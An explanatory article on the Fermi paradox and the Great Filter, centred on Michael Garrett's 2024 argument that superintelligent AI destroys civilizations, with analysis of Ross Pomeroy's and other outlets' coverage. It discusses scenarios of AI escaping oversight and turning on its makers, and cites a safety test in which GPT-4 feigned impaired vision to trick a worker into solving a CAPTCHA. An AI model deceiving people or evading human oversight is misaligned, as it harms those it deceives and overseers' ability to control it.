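# Ross Pomeroy on AI, the Fermi Paradox and the Great Filter

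## The missing aliens and the Great Filter, from 1950 to 2023

Steven Ross Pomeroy edits the science news site RealClearScience and writes for the online magazine Big Think on topics ranging from hangover cures and jet engines to AI systems that deceive. His articles on AI and the missing aliens concern the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. They also cover the answer the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), that AI destroys technical civilizations before they can settle a second planet.

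### Fermi's question

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. According to legend, he did so during the Second World War or shortly after it. In *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), Eric Jones, a scientist at the laboratory, published letters from the three physicists who had eaten with Fermi: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They disagreed about the year, but Konopinski remembered that on the way to lunch they had discussed a recent *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carry New York's trash cans off to a flying saucer. The magazine printed it on May 20, 1950, so Jones settled on that summer.

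The conversation had moved on by the time the group sat down. Then Fermi asked, "where is everybody?", and the others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Teller thought that little came of the question, but York remembered more. He said Fermi went through the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such a planet and of humans given life, then the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that aliens ought to have visited Earth long ago and many times. York also recalled three reasons Fermi gave for their absence, though his memory of them was so hazy that he told Jones to discount them. Interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. All three are compatible with aliens existing, and the third is broadly the kind of answer Garrett gave in 2024.

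The question has force because the galaxy is so old. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a migration between the stars would fill the galaxy in a few million years. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered settlement by von Neumann probes. These are unmanned, AI-controlled spacecraft that land, mine raw materials, build copies of themselves and launch them onward. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. Allowing time for building at each stop, Bostrom estimated that probes would reach every planet in a couple of million years, or in twenty million at a hundredth of the speed of light. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, so even the slower probes would need only about 0.2 percent of that time.

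Hart, and later the physicist Frank Tipler, concluded that nobody else is out there. Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, calls this the Hart-Tipler conjecture. Bostrom argued that even if every other civilization stayed at home, a single expansionist one would be enough to fill the galaxy. Any explanation of the silence based on how civilizations behave therefore has to hold for practically all of them.

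### The Drake equation

York's version of the lunch contains most of a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake devised a decade later. According to Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, it first went up on a blackboard on November 1, 1961, at a conference that Drake had organized. The meeting, at Green Bank in West Virginia, was tiny. Drake and Sobel (2010), in *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, put it at ten people, with the astronomer Carl Sagan and the chemist Melvin Calvin on the guest list. The equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at one time:

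N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy, in stars per year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of planets around such a star that could support life.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life begins.
- fi is the fraction of living planets that go on to produce intelligent life.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology with signals detectable across space.
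- L is the average number of years for which a civilization stays detectable.

The first six factors collapse into one. R is a number of stars per year, and the next five convert stars into civilizations, so their product is the number of new detectable civilizations per year. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) treats that product as a birth rate, whatever the mechanism behind it, which leaves:

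N = (rate at which detectable civilizations arise) × L

*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) explains the equation's multiplication by comparing it with radioactive decay. If N civilizations exist and each lasts L years on average, then N/L of them stop transmitting every year. The population stays constant when new civilizations appear at the same rate, so setting the arrival rate equal to N/L gives the equation. The paper also corrects a common mistake about L, which in Drake's original formulation is the length of the radio-communicating phase, not the whole life of the civilization. A society could stop leaking radio waves and survive, so a small L does not by itself imply a catastrophe.

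The number of detectable civilizations depends heavily on this last factor. Suppose that one arises in the galaxy every hundred years. The galaxy would hold an average of 100,000 at once if each stayed detectable for ten million years, but only two if each stayed detectable for 200 years. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) models the actual number as a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used to describe counts of independent random events. With a mean of two, the number would be zero about 14 percent of the time. A short enough L can therefore produce a silent galaxy even if life and intelligence are common. Astronomers can count stars and planets, but they can't measure L because they know of no civilization whose detectable period has ended.

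### Hanson's Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay begun in 1996, put the problem in a form that covers the whole history of life. Hanson's starting point is that life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach, and that competition rewards whichever groups spread. Some of humanity's descendants would therefore be likely to settle the planets, then the stars, if they could. A settlement wave of that kind would alter what it touched, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and astronomers see nothing of the sort. They explain what they do see by ordinary dead physics. Hanson then listed a path, admittedly incomplete, from dead matter to such a wave:

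1. The right star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells, such as bacteria
4. Complex single-cell life
5. Reproduction by sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

None of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe seems to have produced a civilization that completed the path in time for humans to notice. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, and Hanson calls the improbability of the whole path the "Great Filter". Biologists have plausible accounts of why each past step was fairly easy, and technological optimists have a plausible account of why the last step will be, but at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

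The filter is early if the improbable steps come before humanity's present stage, which would mean humans have already passed it. A late filter would lie between the present and wide colonization, and civilizations like this one would nearly always fail. Every past step that turns out to have been easy leaves more of the filter in the future. Hanson concluded that a radio signal from aliens would be bad news, because it would show that life often gets as far as radio and then no further.

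Hanson showed that the time a past step took is a poor guide to how unlikely it was. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar almost always runs out of time. But in the rare cases when all five open within the hour, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Evolution on Earth is like one of those rare cases, since otherwise nobody would be here to study it. A step that took a few hundred million years may therefore have been very unlikely, and the fossil record would not show it.

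Hanson guessed from the spacing of major changes in that record that there were seven to nine hard biological steps. Adding two more, a suitable planet at the start and humanity's survival at the end, gives about eleven. If the odds of passing each step were one in a hundred, the combined odds would be one in 10²², and the visible universe has roughly 10²² stars. Humanity would then have a one percent chance of passing the final step. Hanson thought, however, that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps that scientists understand least, and he did not insist that the odds were equal at every step.

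Hanson was more skeptical of social explanations. If nuclear war or ecological collapse destroyed all but one in a million worlds at humanity's stage, that would still account for only six of the 22 powers of ten. His essay counts small, intelligent, self-reproducing machines among the likely colonists, not among the causes of failure.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom brought the argument to a general readership in *MIT Technology Review* in 2008, writing that he hoped probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets of one solar system, he argued, it must have begun on a vast number of planets across the galaxy. The origin of life could then not be the improbable step, and the filter would have to come later. Finding bacteria would still leave most of the evolutionary path as a possible location for the filter. Finding vertebrate fossils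 would rule out nearly all of it, and Bostrom called such a find potentially "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

The inference holds only if life began independently on Earth and Mars. Hanson had pointed out that if rocks carried life from one planet to the other, its presence on both would reveal little about how easily life starts. Bostrom acknowledged that a barren Mars would not make humanity safe either, because a filter can have both an early part and a late part.

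In Bostrom's view, a past step is a good candidate for the early part of the Great Filter if it happened only once and took a very long time after its preconditions were in place. Eyes and wings evolved repeatedly, so they don't qualify. The step from simple cells to complex cells with a nucleus took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. Bostrom argued that the existence of humans doesn't show whether intelligence is common or very rare, because in either case every observer would find itself on a planet where intelligence arose.

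Bostrom argued that a collapse like Rome's could not be a late filter, because a delay of a thousand years would matter little to a civilization with a head start of millions of years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not qualify either, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Bostrom thought the most likely candidate was a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that destroys almost all of them. Bostrom listed superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the dangers, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and permanent totalitarian rule, but did not single it out.

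### AI as a candidate before Garrett

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Garrett, in *Is AI to blame for our failure to find alien civilizations?*, adds that it would not be limited to the speed at which humans learn. Mark Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, uses a slightly lower threshold, general AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. Bailey chaired the department of cyber intelligence and data science at National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, and wrote the paper in spring 2023 to help the US Intelligence Community rank long-term dangers.

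Bailey worked by elimination. He ruled out early filters first because they would make Earth exceptional, whereas under the Copernican principle scientists should treat Earth as a typical planet of its kind. This is the weakest step in the paper's argument, and Bostrom had answered it fifteen years earlier by pointing out that people can only observe a planet that produced people, so Earth is not a random sample of planets.

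Bailey next dismissed natural disasters as the filter, citing an estimate that the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even the higher figure comes to about seven percent over a thousand years, far too little to stop nearly every civilization in the centuries before it reaches other worlds. Bailey also argued that humans underestimate such disasters, because a planet where the worst had happened would have no one to record it. That point is sound, but it weakens the case for dismissing them, since sterilizing events are better candidates for the filter if they are more common than the record suggests.

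That left the dangers a civilization creates for itself. Bailey thought climate change was slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, states control their spread, and humanity has so far survived them. AI lacks these limits. It spreads easily, and its makers do not fully understand its behavior.

Bailey explained why AI might turn against its makers by distinguishing the objectives designers give a system from the goals it develops itself, and by drawing on two theses from Bostrom's other work. The first is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. The second is that almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and a guarantee of survival, so systems with quite different aims would tend to compete with humans for the same things. Humans might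 then quickly lose control of a system that could improve its own code. Bailey compared the outcome to the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals.

As present-day evidence, Bailey cited a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to have impaired vision to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The test shows that a model could deceive someone to complete a task. That falls far short of Bostrom's standard, which requires the same technology to ruin almost every civilization that invents it, and Bailey did not estimate how often that would happen. He conceded in the paper that no astrobiological evidence yet supports the idea.

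Bailey also considered a second version, in which the filter is an alien AI that has outlived its creators and moves through space destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. In that case, humanity might be wise not to reveal its position. But a machine that expands through the galaxy is the kind of colonist Hart and Hanson expected to see, so this version leaves unexplained why we haven't seen one.

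Bailey called for the United States to lead an effort toward a global moratorium on some forms of AI research, and for its intelligence agencies to study the risk with their allies. The argument soon reached readers beyond intelligence officers. In *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”*, written for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai summed it up as the claim that aliens, or future humans, "inevitably get wiped out" by powerful AI. Bailey had been less certain, calling AI "a good candidate" for the Great Filter.

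## Garrett's 2024 argument that superintelligence is the filter

Michael Garrett was director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester when his five-page paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (2024) appeared in *Acta Astronautica*. He cites both Hanson and Bailey, and like Bailey he proposes AI as a late filter. But Garrett also estimates how long a typical civilization would last, so he can put that figure into the Drake equation and compare the result with what radio telescopes have found.

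### The premises

Garrett assumes that technical civilizations develop AI. He writes that the shift AI brings is something "all biologically-based technical civilisations will encounter". This assumption rests on the one species known to have built AI. A civilization that banned AI research and kept to the ban would be an exception.

Garrett argues that AI advances faster than the ability to settle other worlds, citing recent history. AI has improved quickly, while plans for living on other planets lay mostly dormant between the Apollo program and the recent efforts of private companies. Developers can improve AI on Earth, whereas settlers need rockets, life support and shelter from radiation. Garrett's references include a study of the medical problems of a journey to Mars and a book, co-written by the astronomer Michel Mayor, whose French title means "We will not live on Mars, or anywhere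 else". He adds that humans may need ASI to help them build the infrastructure for living across the solar system. If so, they would have to survive the dangers of ASI before they could use it to settle other worlds.

The danger comes in two stages. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups are likely to turn it into a weapon, and a clash between them could escalate to nuclear war. This stage doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. In a May 2024 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, Garrett gives two reasons to expect it. People already hand over power to AI systems because the systems do useful work faster than humans can, and governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because it gives them an advantage.

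In the later stage, an ASI redesigns itself and moves beyond any oversight. It might treat its makers' need for energy and other resources as a nuisance. For this stage Garrett relies on earlier warnings, including a 2014 BBC interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The military stage has more present-day evidence behind it, but a war is a weaker filter because a civilization could collapse and then recover, as in Bostrom's example of Rome.

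Garrett's last premise is that a species on one planet has no refuge. He argues that a single disaster can destroy everything such a species has, while settlements on several worlds would give it backups. Distant outposts could also be used to test advanced AI "without the immediate risk of global annihilation". The case for settling other worlds works well for a war or an accident on one planet, but less well for a hostile ASI, which could follow the settlers.

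These premises show at most that a civilization could die this way. Garrett can explain the silence only if almost every civilization does. He thinks it "probable that all technical civilisations will significantly miscalculate" the effects of AI, because no earlier technology has changed so quickly. This is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody knows how the transition will end even for humans. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) questioned the word "probable" because it relies so heavily on a human outlook.

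### What happens to the ASI

In Garrett's war scenario, the machines are destroyed along with their makers. If an ASI outlives its makers, he expects it to be very well suited to space exploration, with "the potential to spread its presence throughout the Galaxy". It would withstand long journeys and harsh conditions better than living things.

Astronomers have found no sign of such machines. Garrett refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A Type II civilization uses the output of a whole star, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy. Because astronomers have found neither type, he concludes that they are extremely rare or do not exist, and that something stops technical civilizations within a few centuries of emerging.

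That conclusion uses the silence as evidence that surviving machines do not spread, but it does not explain what stops them. The war scenario fits the silence better because it leaves no machines to find.

### A lifetime of 100 to 200 years

Garrett reasons that almost all civilizations collapse on a timescale set by their widespread adoption of AI. If they must collapse before becoming multiplanetary, he estimates that L, the lifetime of a communicating civilization in the Drake equation, is about 100 to 200 years.

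The article in The Conversation gives the dates used for the lower figure. Humans became able to send and receive interstellar signals in about 1960, and Garrett expects ASI in about 2040, 80 years later. A 200-year lifetime starting in 1960 would end in 2160, which would leave more than a century for ASI to arrive late or take time to do its damage.

Garrett therefore bases his estimate on human civilization alone, which has not ended, so its end date is a forecast. He assumes that it will end badly and applies its timetable to the whole galaxy.

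L is an average lifetime, so a few long-lived civilizations can raise it sharply. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 civilizations die after 200 years, and the remaining one settles other worlds and stays detectable for ten million years. The average would be about 10,200 years, roughly fifty times Garrett's upper figure. For L to stay near 200 years, the filter has to stop far more than 999 in every 1,000.

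### How many civilizations exist at once

Garrett sorts the first six factors of the Drake equation into an astronomical group and a biological group, and gives each group a combined value of 0.1:

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N comes to one or two.

The astronomical value is the number of habitable planets that form in the galaxy each year. Garrett took it from Prantzos's *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020), which starts from the galaxy's historical average of eight new stars a year. Prantzos counted only the tenth of them with about the Sun's mass, since heavier stars burn out too soon and lighter ones make poor hosts. About 20 percent of sunlike stars have a planet of roughly the right size and orbit. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.16, which Prantzos rounded to 0.1, or one habitable planet every ten years. He considered the 20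 percent optimistic, but including small red stars would raise the number of planets by a factor of ten to twenty.

The biological value is far less certain. It is the chance that a habitable planet goes on to produce life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. Garrett's source, Tsumura's *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020), collects earlier estimates of this chance, which range from about 1 down to less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists and astronomers tend to favor the high values, and many biologists prefer much lower ones. Garrett's 0.1 is near the top of the range, and he describes his version of the equation as optimistic.

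Tsumura also re-estimated one part of the biological value, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence. From the fossil record, he calculated that life on Earth had a 99.85 percent chance of avoiding total extinction in any three-million-year period. Over about four billion years, the chance of survival falls to about 15 percent. Tsumura used 15 percent as the fraction because he assumed that complex life always evolves wherever life lasts long enough, which skeptical biologists dispute.

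Other assumptions give a different number of civilizations for the same lifetime. Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, also set L at 100 years but assumed that every suitable planet produces a communicating civilization when it reaches about Earth's present age. They estimated that there are 36 civilizations, with a range from 4 to 211, and that the nearest could be up to 17,000 light-years away.

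### An illustration: four civilizations in the galaxy

The following numbers are an illustration, not Garrett's own. Suppose that 0.02 new civilizations arise in the galaxy each year, or one every fifty years. This is twice the rate Garrett uses. If each civilization lasts 200 years, then:

N = 0.02 × 200 = 4

A flat disc 100,000 light-years wide has an area of about 7.9 billion square light-years. If the four civilizations were spread evenly over it, each would have about two billion square light-years to itself, and neighbors would be some 40,000 light-years apart. For small numbers of civilizations, Prantzos calculates this spacing as D = 2R/√N, where R is the galaxy's radius and N is the number of civilizations. He uses a slightly smaller galaxy, with a radius of 40,000 light-years, which gives a spacing of exactly 40,000 light-years for four civilizations.

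A radio message would take 40,000 years to cross that gap, and a reply would take just as long. The senders would die out within 200 years. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) puts the limit on a two-way exchange at half the distance light travels in a civilization's lifetime. For a 200-year lifetime, that is 100 light-years, so none of the four could exchange signals with another.

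Short-lived civilizations could still detect one another's signals. A signal that left its planet 40,000 years ago can reach Earth today, long after the civilization that sent it has gone. Each civilization's signals would take 200 years to pass Earth, and signals from a new civilization would arrive every 50 years on average, so signals from about four civilizations would be passing at any moment. Short lifetimes rule out conversation, but they don't fully explain why nobody has noticed the signals. The signals must also be faint or come from parts of the sky where no telescope is pointed.

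### Consistency with the silent sky

Garrett says his estimate of L is consistent with the null results of recent SETI surveys, and the arithmetic supports this. The galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars. If only one or two of them host a detectable civilization, a survey of a few thousand stars has almost no chance of including one. He therefore favors surveys of the whole sky, and thinks astronomers give too little attention to a telescope's field of view.

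He also argues that civilizations like this one would be hard to detect. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a copy of present-day Earth could be detected with instruments that exist now or are in development. These instruments could pick up its mobile phone networks from no more than four light-years away, slightly less than the distance to the nearest star. They could detect its powerful radar, which astronomers use to study planets and asteroids, from up to 12,000 light-years away, but those transmissions are intermittent and go out in narrow beams.

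Recent searches have found nothing, but they could have missed a lot. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for radio emission spread over a wide band of frequencies. After setting aside stars that could produce such emission naturally, he found about as many detections as would be expected by chance. But for a typical star, the survey could have detected a steady transmitter only if it were about a million times stronger than Earth's present radio leakage.

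Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reported on more than 70,000 stars and about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. He concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter strong enough for his search to detect. At 20,000 light-years, a detectable transmitter would need more than 2,000 times the power of the former planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. If the same limit held for all 100 billion stars in the galaxy, there could still be about six million such transmitters, so the search can't distinguish Garrett's one or two civilizations from a million.

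An observation can be consistent with a hypothesis without supporting it. It supports the hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and silence is just as likely under several rival explanations. If the biological value were 10⁻¹⁰, which is far from the lowest in Tsumura's list, N would be only 0.1 even if every civilization lasted for ten billion years. The sky would then be silent because civilizations almost never arise, not because of AI.

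The silence is also compatible with civilizations that are common and last much longer than 200 years. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) assumed a million Earthlike planets, each of which produces a technological civilization at some point in about five billion years. They found that civilizations could last up to about 5,000 years if the galaxy held no more than one at a time on average. If fewer planets produce civilizations, the limit is longer. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction.

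In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), Garrett used the same inputs to the Drake equation but attributed the silence to civilizations soon moving beyond technology we can detect. The null results fit both of his explanations, so they give no reason to prefer the one in which AI destroys its makers.

### Regulation and settlement

Garrett recommends that governments quickly set up rules for the development of AI and that humanity speed up its expansion beyond Earth. On regulation, he cites the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the rules for generative AI that China published in July 2023, among other sources. But he doubts that rules will be enough. He writes in The Conversation that rogue organizations would be hard to control even if every country agreed to strict rules. Settlement beyond Earth would give humanity a second chance if regulation failed.

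Both recommendations assume that humans can succeed where almost every other civilization has failed. Those civilizations would have had the same reasons to regulate AI and settle new planets, so the stronger Garrett's filter is, the less reason there is to expect either measure to work. The case for regulating AI does not depend on the filter, however, because the military dangers he describes would be just as serious if humans were alone in the galaxy.

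In an article in The Conversation, Garrett made the case to the public without the equations. He described it as a "wake-up call" and focused mainly on military AI, citing the war in Gaza as a demonstration of its advantages. He warned that handing decisions to machines for tactical gain could set off a chain of escalating attacks and destroy both humanity and its AI.

He also shortened the typical lifetime to less than 100 years, but still told readers to expect "only a handful" of civilizations in the galaxy at any time. With the inputs from his journal paper, a lifetime of 80 years, from 1960 to 2040, gives an average of 0.8 detectable civilizations. If the number varies at random around that average, the galaxy would have no detectable civilization about 45 percent of the time.

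## How Pomeroy reported the argument

Pomeroy's one confirmed article on the Fermi Paradox is *12 Possible Reasons We Haven't Found Aliens*, a short list he wrote for RealClearScience. Space.com and Live Science both reprinted it. He does not mention AI, the Great Filter or Garrett, and the list is probably several years older than Garrett's paper. Pomeroy counts eighty years of radio telescopes, and the first ones date from the 1930s, which suggests he wrote the list in the 2010s. Live Science's copy also has a picture caption about a possible signal from the star HD 164595, which was in the news in August 2016.

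It is unconfirmed whether Pomeroy ever wrote about Garrett's paper. Big Think's author pages for him from 2024 and 2025 describe each article in a line or two but leave out the titles. None of the descriptions mentions Garrett, the Fermi paradox or alien civilizations, but without the titles this doesn't rule out an article about the paper. The closest are a piece about looking for "weird life in weird places" and another about a hypothesis for how life began. The Big Think articles on AI cover topics such as its use by companies and its effect on critical thinking.

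### Pomeroy's twelve reasons

Pomeroy opens with Fermi's 1950 lunch. In his version, Fermi argued that the galaxy is very old and very large, so advanced civilizations have had more than enough time to spread across it. This argument is closer to Hart's from 1975 than to the chain of probabilities York remembered.

Pomeroy then gives twelve possible explanations, with a few sentences on each:

1. There are no aliens.
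2. Life exists elsewhere, but none of it is intelligent.
3. Intelligent species exist but lack advanced technology.
4. Intelligent species destroy themselves.
5. Natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and gamma-ray bursts, wipe life out.
6. The galaxy is so large that alien signals haven't reached Earth yet.
7. Astronomers haven't been looking for long enough.
8. Astronomers are looking in the wrong places.
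9. Aliens communicate in ways humans can't yet detect, perhaps with neutrinos.
10. Everyone is listening and nobody is transmitting.
11. Aliens are deliberately leaving Earth alone.
12. Aliens are already here, and humans haven't noticed.

The fourth reason comes closest to Garrett's argument. Pomeroy suggests that it may be "the nature of intelligent species to commit suicide" through weapons of mass destruction, pollution or a manufactured disease, and so exist only briefly. In the Drake equation, that would mean a small L. Garrett blames one technology and puts the lifetime at 100 to 200 years. Pomeroy gives no figure, and he doesn't explain why almost every species would destroy itself, which would have to happen for self-destruction alone to explain the silence.

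The first three reasons on Pomeroy's list could each be an early Great Filter, and the fourth would be a late one. Pomeroy presents them as separate possibilities and leaves out Hanson's point that ruling out one makes the others more likely. Someone who had read only this list would have no reason to see the discovery of alien life as bad news for humans.

Pomeroy asks why civilizations have not spread across the galaxy, but his reasons six to ten explain only why astronomers haven't picked up their signals. For example, a civilization that communicates with neutrinos could still have sent probes to the solar system. Of the three explanations that York remembered Fermi giving, Pomeroy includes the short life of civilizations but leaves out the two about interstellar flight.

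Pomeroy says the galaxy may have as many as 40 billion Earth-size planets in habitable zones, the regions around stars where a planet could have liquid water. Prantzos's rate of one habitable planet every ten years would give about a billion over ten billion years, or 10 to 20 billion if small red stars are included. The gap between these figures and Pomeroy's matters little compared with the uncertainty about biology. Because of that uncertainty, the number of planets doesn't establish his claim that aliens "should be common".

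His figure for Earth's own signals is more useful. He writes that aliens with telescopes like those on Earth could detect human television and radio broadcasts only from within 0.3 light-years. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so astronomers would miss a civilization even there if it leaked only broadcasts like these. Pomeroy mentions humanity's few deliberate attempts to send strong signals but omits planetary radar, which would be detectable from much farther away.

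Apart from Fermi, the only person Pomeroy cites is Andrew Fain of the space news site Universe Today. Fain compared the search to trying to reach a friend on a CB radio with 250 billion channels without knowing which one to use. Pomeroy uses this to illustrate the problem of pointing a telescope in the wrong direction, although the comparison is about choosing the wrong frequency, which can also make a search fail.

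Pomeroy offers few opinions of his own. He says it seems unlikely that humans are alone, and he considers the chance of a government cover-up remote. He hedges most of the other explanations with "may" or "could" and doesn't rank them or object to them. He ends with a joke that if aliens are already here, they are more likely to be disguised as lab mice.

### How other outlets reported Garrett's paper

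Garrett's paper had gone online by April 1, 2024, and news sites soon picked it up. The abstract was the easiest part to report, but it gives an incomplete picture of the argument. In it, Garrett describes his versions of the Drake equation as "optimistic" and calls for regulation of AI. But he also writes that the filter's timing suggests technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years, which makes the figure sound like a finding, when in the paper it depends on a forecast. The abstract also leaves out the possibility that astronomers might see a surviving ASI.

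Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven’t encountered alien civilizations?* closely followed the abstract on how long civilizations last. It said that Garrett's argument "suggests a typical longevity of any technical civilization of less than 200 years", and called this disheartening. James Felton's April 12 article for IFLScience, *New solution to the Fermi paradox suggests the great filter is nearly upon us*, had a more alarming headline but more careful text. Felton quoted a sentence of Garrett's that begins "If ASI limits the communicative lifespan", so readers could see that the short lifetime was a supposition. He ended with the possibility that the filter lies ahead, which is a weaker claim than the headline's.

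The outlets also defined the Great Filter differently. Felton described a barrier to the development of life or civilization, which covers both early and late filters and is close to Hanson's meaning. The report on Universe Today's *Artificial Intelligence* page described something that stops intelligent life from spreading between planets and stars, which covers only late filters. Advanced Science News described a barrier that "prevents the emergence of intelligent life". That definition doesn't fit Garrett's filter, because a species has to be intelligent before it can build AI.

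Universe Today gave climate change, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supernovae and plagues as examples of possible filters before turning to AI. The fourth and fifth reasons on Pomeroy's list cover similar disasters, but he separates self-inflicted ones from natural ones such as asteroid strikes, which Bostrom had ruled out as a late filter. In his own article for The Conversation, Garrett described a threshold that stops "most life" from becoming a spacefaring civilization, although stopping most of it would not be enough to explain an empty galaxy.

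Felton began with the whole universe, which he said contains roughly 200 billion trillion stars. Garrett's calculation covers only the Milky Way, which has 100 billion or so. If one or two civilizations existed for every 100 billion stars, the universe would contain two to four trillion of them at any time. Garrett's filter would therefore make civilizations rare within each galaxy but leave trillions across the universe.

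Advanced Science News mentioned two rival ideas. The zoo hypothesis, Pomeroy's eleventh reason, is that aliens are leaving Earth alone. The dark forest theory is that civilizations stay hidden because they fear attack. Advanced Science News also listed the Fermi paradox as an explanation, though the paradox is the problem these ideas are meant to solve. Pomeroy's list shows more clearly how many explanations fit the silence, but he gives each too little space to explain how it would work.

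Universe Today quoted Garrett's warning about the threat AI poses "without practical regulation", which made the practical purpose of his paper clear. ScienceAlert republished the article with an opening that asked whether humans can understand how quickly AI will develop and, if they can't, whether that is the Great Filter. In this framing, the danger comes from the limits of human understanding as well as from the machines, much as it does in Garrett's prediction that civilizations will misjudge the effects of AI. Advanced Science News was more hopeful, writing that "not all is doom and gloom" before discussing the benefits and risks of AI.

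## Objections to the AI filter and the work that followed

### Where are the machines?

Garrett accepts that an ASI might outlive its makers and spread across the galaxy. If so, the silence is evidence against destructive machines as well as living aliens. Hanson raised this objection in passing, writing that some disaster might well stop humanity from reaching the stars, but that it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI". Lewis (2015) made this remark the subject of a blog post, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

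According to Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, the Great Filter prevents a civilization from becoming "big and visible on astronomical scales". A machine that kills its makers and then spreads between the stars has passed that filter. Garrett's own inputs strengthen this objection. One new civilization every hundred years comes to ten million in a billion years, and if each left an ASI behind, every one of those machines must have failed to spread or chosen not to.

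The short online post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* presents the same reasoning as a choice. If AI is easy to build, humans may be about to build it, so the filter must already be behind them. A reader replied that the argument needs much stronger proof than usual that colonizing the universe is easy, because a Great Filter implies that something surprising happens somewhere. The surprise could be that expansion is harder than it looks, even for machines.

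Craig Walton, an earth scientist who studies the origins of life, developed the objection in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. For AI to be the filter, it has to be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers and then lose all interest in expanding. Walton was answering a 2024 essay in *Scientific American* by the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggest that most aliens may be machines. They reason that natural selection rewards the fittest, but that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all".

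Walton replied that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and a non-random way of choosing between variants, and that software already has all three. A machine that copied itself across the galaxy couldn't keep the copies identical, because messages between them would take thousands of years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials. The copies that spread best would become the most common. Walton accepts that an AI could avoid this process by never expanding, so Rees and Livio's quiet machine is possible. But Garrett's argument works only if every ASI is like that, including those that killed their makers in a fight over energy and would find far more of it elsewhere.

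In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), AI dominates the Milky Way but ignores living things because it sees them as neither a threat nor a resource. That could explain why no machines have contacted Earth, but not why astronomers can't see them. Such indifference also fits poorly with a theory in which AI exterminates life.

The other possible answer is that the ASI dies too. Walton finds it contrived that a machine would outlive its makers and then destroy itself before leaving home, and thinks a single event that kills both is more reasonable. One reader suggested that an AI could outlive its makers and then die if it had copied human skills well enough to destroy people but later made a fatal mistake in an unfamiliar situation. A reply in the same discussion was that simple machines are already leaving the solar system, so one able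 to exterminate humanity should be able to leave too. Garrett's war scenario avoids this problem, but only if no survivors can rebuild.

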